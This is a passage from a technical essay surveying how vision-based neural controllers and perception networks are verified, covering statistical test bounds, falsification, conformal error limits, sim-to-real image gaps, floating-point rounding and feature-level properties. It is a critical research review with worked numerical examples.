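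Testing also treats the simulator as a black box. It doesn't require bounding a renderer's depth sorting or training a surrogate, so the result applies to the simulator's own images. The same procedure works on real photographs if someone can supply the correct answers.

Testing can limit how common crashes could be in cells that a verifier leaves undecided. In the colour version of the braking system, 1,825 cells have no verdict, but the Stanford group had already simulated 5,000 random starts in each of them without a crash. If those starts were independent and evenly spread, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.06% of the possible starts in any single cell lead to a crash. For a limit that holds in all 1,825 cells at once with the same confidence, the figure rises to 0.21%.

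### Rare failures in one place

The bound limits the number of failures but not their location. If the danger zone on the 7 × 7 grid includes the middle row, a network could miss every lone obstacle in the zone and still fail on only 28 of the 19,650 images, because 94% of the images contain three obstacles. This network would pass 500 tests drawn uniformly at random from these images about half the time. A tester who randomly picked the number of obstacles, from zero to three, and then their positions would draw a lone obstacle in the danger zone in one test out of seven and notice the problem almost immediately.

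At 30 images per second, a failure rate of one in a million means one wrong image in about nine hours of driving. If the failures are scattered, the network gets the next image right a thirtieth of a second later. But if they all involve white trucks against a bright sky, the same rate could mean 100 wrong images in a row about every 900 hours, as the car approaches a truck.

In *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), simulated robots followed each other by camera. An error bound calibrated on easy positions was too small near the edges of the camera's view and led to safety violations. A bound calibrated on difficult positions was so large that the controller often found no permitted command.

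Even a method that samples the whole state space does not reveal where the failures are. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains controllers whose guarantee holds everywhere except in a small region, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. According to the 2026 survey, a Lipschitz constant for the system can remove this exception. But someone has to know the constant, and the pose estimator's bounds showed how easily people can get such values wrong.

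Proofs have trouble with rare cases for a different reason. S is usually a box of parameter ranges, and its corners can combine values that never occur together, such as a midday sun and the brightness of late dusk. A single failure in such a corner makes the property false. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) criticises deterministic verifiers for this strictness. A developer can remove the corner from S, but only if they know that those values never occur together.

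A verifier can also take input probabilities into account. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into regions, identify some as entirely safe and others as entirely unsafe, and compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. For example, if the safe regions have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of a safe output lies between 97% and 99%. Samples help decide where to divide the space, but the range holds whichever samples are drawn. It does require the right input distribution, and the verifier still has to bound the network's output on each region.

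### Searching for failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures, so developers also search for them deliberately. To do this, they first need to describe which scenes are possible. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language for this. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes, and about 20 lines are enough to describe bumper-to-bumper traffic. A longer version (2020) adds scenes that change over time. Li and colleagues (2024) used probabilistic programs for a similar purpose when certifying global robustness. They wanted a distribution that concentrates on inputs that make sense to people, mostly avoids the borders between classes, and allows fast sampling.

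*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that draws scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator and scores how well the system met its specification. This search for violations is called falsification. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains how VerifAI's active samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scenes. For the braking car, the score could be the car's distance from the obstacle when it stops. If the car stops 8 metres away in ordinary light but only 3 metres away in low sun, the sampler tries more scenes with low sun and may find one in which the car crashes.

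A crash disproves the property and gives the developer a failure to study. If the search finds no crash, however, we can't conclude anything about the property. The 3/n limit doesn't apply, because each scene depends on earlier results and the sampler no longer follows the original distribution. The search may have tested only scenes with low sun when the network's real weakness was white trucks. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *ScenicProver* that falsification provides no probabilistic guarantee, and they build their own tool on ordinary random sampling.

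ScenicProver combines such tests with proofs. In its main example, a braking system takes the median of three distance estimates, which come from a radar, a laser and a camera network. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera network has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three estimates are within the permitted error, so the median is too, whatever the camera network outputs. Testing is needed only for conditions in which at least one of the guarantees doesn't apply.

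Testing only the conditions where the manufacturers' two guarantees don't both apply can put a tighter limit on the failure rate with the same number of tests. Suppose both guarantees apply 80% of the time. If 3,000 tests spread over all conditions produce no failures, they limit the failure rate to 0.1%. If all 3,000 cover only the remaining 20%, they limit the failure rate to 0.1% within that part, or 0.02% overall. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees from this approach than from testing the whole system with the same computing budget. The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being correct and on an accurate estimate of how often they apply.

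### A sampled error bound inside a proof

Statistical guarantees become hard to interpret when the sampled quantity is itself a probability. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise robustness measures that report the probability that an image's probability of failure is below some tolerance, and then attach a confidence level to that report. They propose a single measure for the whole data distribution and estimate it with a hypothesis test.

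In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use samples only for the part of the system that is hard to model. They treat the perception network's output as the true value plus an error and find a limit on the error from samples, so they need no mathematical model of the camera. They then compute the reachable set as if the error could take any value within that limit.

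The limit comes from conformal prediction. Suppose someone has measured 99 errors and will measure one more under the same conditions. The new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the first 99. Because errors within a run are related, Geng and colleagues rank whole runs by their largest error.

They also divide the states into regions with separate limits, because perception is harder in some places than in others. The regions share the permitted 5%, so with seven equal shares each gets about 0.7%. If all 1,500 calibration runs pass through a region, its limit is the tenth largest of the 1,500 errors. The chance that a run exceeds the limit in at least one region is at most the sum of the shares, which is 5%.

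The first test uses Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images of 400 × 600 pixels. Of 4,000 simulated runs, 500 were used to determine the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to check them. The table compares equal shares with an earlier method that sets a separate limit for each time step.

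| Error limits | Total width of reachable sets | Test runs within the limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 95.3% | 100 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| By time step (narrowest result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

The total covers 90 steps, so with seven regions the computed position is uncertain by 0.05 on average, in a valley 1.8 units wide. In the best results for a small racing car that takes a corner using laser measurements, the car stayed 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for limits by time step. The computing time was about 200 hours for both.

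A 95% guarantee allows one run in 20 to leave the computed sets, although such a run need not end in a crash. A stricter guarantee needs far more data because the limit has to be one of the measured errors. Allowing only one run in a million to leave the sets takes at least 999,999 calibration runs, or about seven million through each region if seven regions share the risk equally. These numbers are of the same order of magnitude as the three million clean tests in the simple bound.

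### A probability model of perception errors

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate how likely each size of error is instead of only limiting the largest. They also check whether those estimates still hold in a new environment. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the states into cells, place the system in each cell many times, and record the perception network's estimates.
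2. For each cell, compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. If 20 out of 200 estimates are one cell too far to the left, the 95% interval for that error runs from about 6% to 15%.
3. For each combination of true cell and estimate, work out the controller's command and mark every cell that the system could reach next.
4. Use a model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in such a model, to find the lowest possible probability of success. It assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the worst of the marked cells.
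5. Collect estimates in the new environment and compute how likely it is that their probabilities lie within the old intervals.

The first three steps produce an interval Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state.

Step 5 uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a confidence for each cell. The method starts by treating every possible set of probabilities for the cell's estimates as equally plausible, then updates this assumption with the new counts. In one example with 11 possible estimates, four occur 3, 7, 11 and 7 times, and the other seven never occur. Adding one to every count gives 4, 8, 12 and 8 for those four and 1 for each of the others. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the method draws many sets of probabilities. The confidence for the cell is the share of these sets in which every probability falls within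 its interval.

### How the confidence levels combine

Three numbers describe the result. α is the risk that the original samples were misleading, β is the highest probability of failure that the model allows, and γ is the probability that the new environment doesn't fit the model. The guarantee for the original environment is that a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, with confidence 1 − α. For example, if α = 0.05 and β = 0.31, one can be 95% confident that at least 69% of runs succeed.

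In the new environment, 1 − γ replaces 1 − α, because the intervals now have to contain the new probabilities rather than the old ones. A smaller α makes the intervals wider and so more likely to contain the new probabilities. But wider intervals also allow worse cases, which the model checker includes in its analysis, so the guaranteed success rate falls.

The printed algorithm doesn't fully provide the first guarantee. It divides α among the possible estimates within a cell, but not among the cells. With 576 cells and α = 0.05, the expected number of cells with a wrong interval could be as high as 29, although it is probably smaller because the intervals are conservative. The algorithm also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred. By the 3/n rule, an error that never appeared in 200 samples could still have a probability of 1.5%.

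The second guarantee has a larger gap. It requires the new probabilities to fit in every cell at once, but Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the cells because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The method treats the cells as independent, so the probability that they all fit is the product of their confidences. With a median of 78% and only 100 cells, this product is at most about 4 in a million. The median is a useful indicator of change, but it isn't the 1 − γ in the theorem.

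### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, an agent has to get within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier. The experiment uses no camera and simulates perception errors with random noise. Peper and colleagues took 200 estimates in each of 576 cells. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed success rate was 69% from the farthest start and 84% from the nearest. They then shifted the noise so that the agent aimed at the wrong place. The table shows some of the results, each from 1,000 runs.

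| Shift (units) | Successful runs | Median confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| None (four sets of runs) | 100% | 65–78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The check separated all ten shifted environments from the unshifted ones. But these were easy cases, since even the smallest shift exceeds the target's radius and causes about half of the runs to fail. Five ordinary test runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those environments fit the model.

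Without a shift, simply testing the complete system gives a much stronger guarantee than the model does. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of runs succeed. The model's figure is lower because it is based on the worst case at every step. However, after a change to the controller, a developer can repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same perception samples, while tests of the complete system would have to start again.

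The guarantee also depends heavily on cell size. It was 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide, 6.7% at 0.8, 69.5% at 0.75 and 99.98% at 0.5. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% above, which also came from cells 0.5 units wide, and Peper and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The second experiment uses noisy images of Mountain Car, with 1,008 cells and 100 images per cell. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed success rate of 99.91% from two starting states, where the car is high on the right-hand slope and moving quickly towards the goal. Under the standard Mountain Car equations, the car reaches the goal from these states in three or four steps even if the controller pushes it backwards the whole time. We therefore learn nothing about the perception network from this guarantee, as with the braking proofs for cars that would have stopped without braking. Peper and colleagues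 give no figure for the usual start at the bottom of the valley, where the car depends on its position estimates for much longer.

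## What a proof about simulated images says about real ones

The proofs about road scenes, runways and braking apply only to the simulator or the surrogate, although Peper and colleagues did compare their model with a second environment. A real car uses camera images. Let h(s, w) be the real image at configuration s, where w stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as drizzle or dirt on the lens. The proofs bound |p(g(s)) − d|, but a manufacturer wants a bound on |p(h(s, w)) − d| for the program that runs in the car. For the first bound to support the second, the real scene must correspond to a configuration in S, the real image must resemble the simulated one, the program must compute what the verifier analysed, and the property must express what people need from the car.

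### Conditions without a parameter

The colour version of the braking system varies the distance, the speed and the height of the sun. It has no setting for fog, so we learn nothing about fog from its 4,677 proved cells, and the results give no sign of the omission. A parameter whose range is too narrow is easier to handle than a missing one, because the car has a value to check. For example, it can work out the sun's height from the time and place, and hand over control if the height lies outside S.

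S contains every combination of parameter values, including those nobody thought of. For example, if the colour of a truck and the brightness of the sky are both parameters, S includes a white truck against a bright sky.

Adding parameters to the simulator would let a proof cover more conditions. Suppose a developer lists ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as fog, a wet road and a scratched lens. They form 1,024 combinations. If each took as long to verify as the greyscale braking proof, the total would be about 1.07 million GPU-hours, or a little over six weeks on 1,000 GPUs. A large company could afford that. It would be harder to render all ten conditions believably and to identify conditions missing from the list.

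Geng and colleagues note that geometric models of the camera work well for runways and lanes but poorly in unstructured environments. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method for scenes that split into separate objects, but says that real-world use would need further guarantees about the transfer from simulation to reality.

### The same scene, simulated and real

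In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's output changes between real and synthetic images of the same scene. They took 96 frames from KITTI, a set of real driving recordings, and used image generators to make a counterpart of each in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, which re-creates the recordings with the same camera path. A fixed network then marked the drivable area in both images. For the basic generator, the area marked in both images averaged only 38% of the area marked in either.

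This figure measures agreement, but it also puts an upper limit on accuracy. One minus the overlap is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. If the true drivable area is the same in both images, the network's average distances from the truth on the real and synthetic images must add up to at least 62%. Its average overlap with the truth is therefore at most 69% on at least one of the two sets.

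Image similarity did not predict this agreement well. Of ten generators, the basic one matched its rendered targets best, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.59, but had the lowest overlap. The highest overlap, 58%, came from a generator whose images Safaei and colleagues classed as failures. Figures like those in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), where simulated camera images scored 0.21 against real ones and a mixed-reality set-up scored 0.93, are therefore hard to interpret. The fidelity scores in *Stochastic World Models* are hard to interpret for the same reason.

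Safaei and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image the output depends on. They changed each image as little as possible until the output shifted by a set amount, then recorded which pixels had changed. On 600 generated images from two further scenes, agreement between the outputs had almost no correlation with agreement between these pixel maps. A network might give the same steering angle twice, once because of the lane markings and once because of the sky. A proof over g(S) holds either way, but a network that relies on a simulated sky may not stay accurate under a real one. (The maps are noisy, and for two of the three networks a second way of computing them ranked the generators differently.)

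Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured how moving from simulated to real images affects a guarantee about a satellite's estimated pose. Their network finds 11 known points on the satellite and draws a disk around each, larger where the network's confidence is lower. Conformal prediction scales the disks so that, for example, all 11 true points lie inside their disks in at least 90% of images. The set of poses that fit all the disks then includes the true pose equally often.

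When Chenni and colleagues set the scale with synthetic images and tested on real ones, the guarantee failed. For up to 43.5% of test images, the method returned a set of poses that looked valid but excluded the true one. This guarantee was statistical, but a proved error bound could fail on real images in the same way, with no warning in the network's output.

A second network, trained on unlabelled real images, made the synthetic calibration images look realistic. It left the satellite's geometry unchanged, so the original labels remained correct and no labelled real images were needed. This reduced undetected failures to at most 3.3% and restored the guarantee for permitted failure rates of 10% and above. A developer could try the same approach in verification by training the surrogate on images altered in this way. The proof would then depend on the alteration never moving an object.

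*Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV* (Srinivas, Acharla and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that was trained only on synthetic images, using 77,077 laboratory photographs of a model drone. The network's estimates of the drone's orientation were wrong by 19.18° on average, or 8.74° after smoothing over time.

### What a bound on the image gap would buy

Suppose someone could show that every real image lies within a distance r of the simulated image at the same configuration, and that the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

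|p(h(s, w)) − d| ≤ |p(h(s, w)) − p(g(s))| + |p(g(s)) − d| ≤ L·r + ε

With ε = 2 metres, L = 0.5 metres per unit and r = 3, the real error would be at most 3.5 metres.

The numbers for the braking system are far worse. Its greyscale GAN's images differ from CARLA's by about 0.186 per pixel, which over 32 × 32 pixels gives a distance of 0.186 × 32 ≈ 6. Two such images can be at most 32 apart, but the network's estimates have to span almost 60 metres, so L must be at least about 60/32 ≈ 1.9 metres per unit. L·r is then at least 11 metres, and this covers only the step from the GAN to CARLA.

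L is so large because it has to hold between any two images. One can avoid it by having the verifier check every image within r of a generated one, as Katz and colleagues suggested for the runway. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, worked out what this would give for a closed loop. Their assumption is that the generator's latent z can always bring it close to the real image:

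∀ s, ∀ w, ∃ z: ‖h(s, w) − ĝ(s, z)‖ ≤ r

If this holds, the real vehicle never leaves the computed reachable set. If its state is in the set at one step, the real image is within r of a generated image, so the verification covers both that real image and the resulting command. The next state is therefore also in the set, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

Ma and colleagues assume that such an r exists. They argue that enough training data and a rich enough generator make this plausible, but the assumption covers every possible w, so no collection of photographs can prove it, though photographs can support a weaker version. If 3,000 independent photographs with measured configurations all lie within r of a generated image, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of real images lie farther away, provided that the photographs represent the conditions in which the car will drive.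 The proof would then cover all but that share of images. For vehicle motion, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the simulation error that holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. Deriving such a bound for images is harder because they have thousands of dimensions.

Pixel distance makes r larger than it needs to be. If a camera brightens every pixel of a 32 × 32 image by 0.1, the image moves a Euclidean distance of 3.2, although the scene is just as easy to interpret.

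Other work bounds the average gap. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) bounds the expected change in a driving policy's output by a Lipschitz constant times the expected perception error. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also defines the perception gap as an average, and notes that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality exactly for a policy to transfer well. Averages are useful for training, but the average gap can be small even when a few images are completely wrong, and a proof about all images has to cover those.

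### Rounding

Rounding makes the program in the car slightly different from the network that most verifiers analyse. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. In 64-bit it gives 1 either way. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

Jia and Rinard's attack on verified classifiers succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks with a hidden fault that appears only in certain computing environments. One network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the eight verifiers they tested reliably caught this fault.

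These cases involve deliberate attacks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also examined three networks that nobody had tampered with, using a certifier whose own code is formally verified. It found false certificates only for image changes of about two millionths or less, and the search found none for ordinary test images at the usual sizes of change. Murray then altered the digit network's weights to magnify its rounding errors about a million times. The network's accuracy barely changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false.

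For an honestly trained network, rounding is therefore a tiny problem compared with an image gap of several metres. Rounding matters more if the buyer doesn't trust the network's supplier.

One remedy is Murray's method, which computes a separate bound on the rounding error and requires each certificate's margin to cover it. In 32-bit arithmetic, it kept at least 98.3% of the correctly classified and certified images on four of five image networks and 76.6% on the fifth. In 64-bit arithmetic, it lost none. So far it handles only fully connected networks, although Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions. Szász and colleagues recommend hardware that always performs the operations in the same order, with a verifier that follows that order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error. The binarised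 network in Tiler's road sign experiment is an extreme example of this restriction.

Verifying the network's actual code would be the most direct solution, but the tools aren't ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

### A property that asks too little

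A proof can also succeed because a mislabelled output reverses the property's meaning, or because the property is too weak, like the one in CAMUS that a network would satisfy by always raising an alarm.

The braking property has a similar weakness because it requires only that the car stop before reaching the obstacle. A controller that ignores the camera and always brakes fully would fail only in the about 3,300 cells where no controller can succeed, so it would be safe in about 6,700, more than the 6,536 proved safe for the trained controller. Geng and colleagues avoid this in their smaller braking task by also counting a stop too far from the obstacle as a failure. A developer can look for such weaknesses before running the verifier by asking which useless networks would satisfy the property.

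The property also includes the equations of motion. A real car rolls farther than the benchmark's car, so many of the benchmark's cells that are safe without braking would be unsafe for it.

### Verifying features instead of images

Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, avoided the simulator altogether. They studied a network developed by Audi that turns a camera image into the next point for the car to drive to and the direction it should face there. One property was that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can define a right-hand bend in terms of pixels, but people can recognise one in a photograph. The method has five steps:

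1. Pick a layer near the output. Its values, called features here, summarise the image.
2. Train a small extra network to tell from the features whether the road bends to the right, using images that people have labelled.
3. Run the training images through the main network, and record the lowest and highest value of each feature and of the difference between neighbouring features.
4. Use a verifier to search these ranges for features that the extra network recognises as a right-hand bend and that make the main network suggest steering far to the left.
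5. In the car, check whether the features of each new image lie within the recorded ranges, and give a warning if they don't.

The verifier analyses only the last few layers and the extra network, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. The limits on differences in step 3 rule out many combinations of feature values that the separate ranges allow. If two features both vary from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the separate ranges allow the whole unit square, and the difference limit leaves only 19% of it.

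Cheng and colleagues used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, with varying weather and lanes. They proved the property about steering far to the left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

This proof depends on the accuracy of the extra network rather than the realism of a simulator, because the ranges come from recorded driving data. If the road bends to the right and the extra network misses the bend, the proof doesn't apply to that image. For example, if 5% of images show a right-hand bend and the extra network misses 2% of those, the proof doesn't cover 0.1% of all images. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as statistical unless the extra network is perfect.

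The run-time check solves only part of this problem. An image of a snow-covered bend may produce features within the recorded ranges, and then no warning appears. If the extra network recognises the bend, the proof still holds, because the verifier covered all features in those ranges. If the extra network misses the bend, the proof does not constrain the output, and the extra network is most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

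The method also can't express every condition. The extra network did little better than chance at recognising vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. Cheng and colleagues explain that the last layers keep only information relevant to the output. A network that ignores pedestrians would therefore have no features from which to recognise one, and nobody could state the property it violates. Failure to train the extra network would at least be a clue that the information was missing.

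Later tools have similar elements. Tiler's run-time check compares pixels instead of features. CAISAR can express properties that connect several networks, as a learned input condition requires. Chenni and colleagues' method gives a warning when no pose fits all the disks. Even with these tools, we still need to know how often the extra network is wrong on the road.

### Whether the effort is worthwhile

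The best argument for proofs over simulated images is that each counterexample comes with the configuration that produced it, so developers can try to reproduce the failure in the real world. If the braking network fails at 14 metres with the sun 10° above the horizon, an engineer can put a dummy car at that distance, wait until the sun is at that height, and check whether the network also fails on images from the real camera. When a network fails on a photograph, the engineer may not know whether the distance, the light or something else caused it.

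Proofs are also useful after retraining. Tiler's adaptive version took about nine hours for the road, so it could run overnight after each change. If a cell passed before the change and has a counterexample afterwards, the new network is worse there. A random test would find the problem only if a sample happened to land there. The assumption that connects simulated images with real ones is also explicit, so people can test it and reject it.

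The best argument against this work is that researchers have put most of their effort into the part that is easiest to formalise. The only complete braking proof took 1,043 GPU-hours and used the least faithful generator. Nobody has measured r for a real camera in any of these systems.

The braking comparisons suggest that needing a proof can also lead a manufacturer to choose a slower controller or a less accurate perception network, and so put a less safe car on the road.

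In my view this objection is stronger against using the proofs for certification than against using them to find faults, because a faulty cell is worth investigating even if the simulator is crude. A proved cell is only as reliable as the link between the simulator and the real camera. For a team that already has a verifier, a few thousand photographs with measured distances would probably add more than another thousand GPU-hours.

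### What a space handbook asks for

ECSS is the standards body of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and European industry. According to its *Machine learning handbook* (2024), developers can't yet verify machine learning for critical applications against the standard ECSS software requirements, because those requirements suit deterministic control algorithms. Space agencies also have no finished standards for qualifying such systems, so each project defines its own.

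The handbook gives guidelines, not requirements, for selecting, preparing and validating data and for training and testing models. It covers the robustness of a network to changes in its input and of a closed loop that contains a network. Its references include several papers on formal verification. It excludes software of criticality category A, the highest, so even a complete proof over g(S) would not bring a network in that category within its scope.

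For the networks it does cover, the handbook recommends a "safety cage", a set of other processes that run alongside the network and keep the system away from catastrophic states. In the braking car, this could be a short conventional program that reads the distance from a radar and brakes fully once the car has barely enough room to stop. Engineers could verify that program with established methods, and its guarantee would depend on the radar and the brakes but not on the camera's images.
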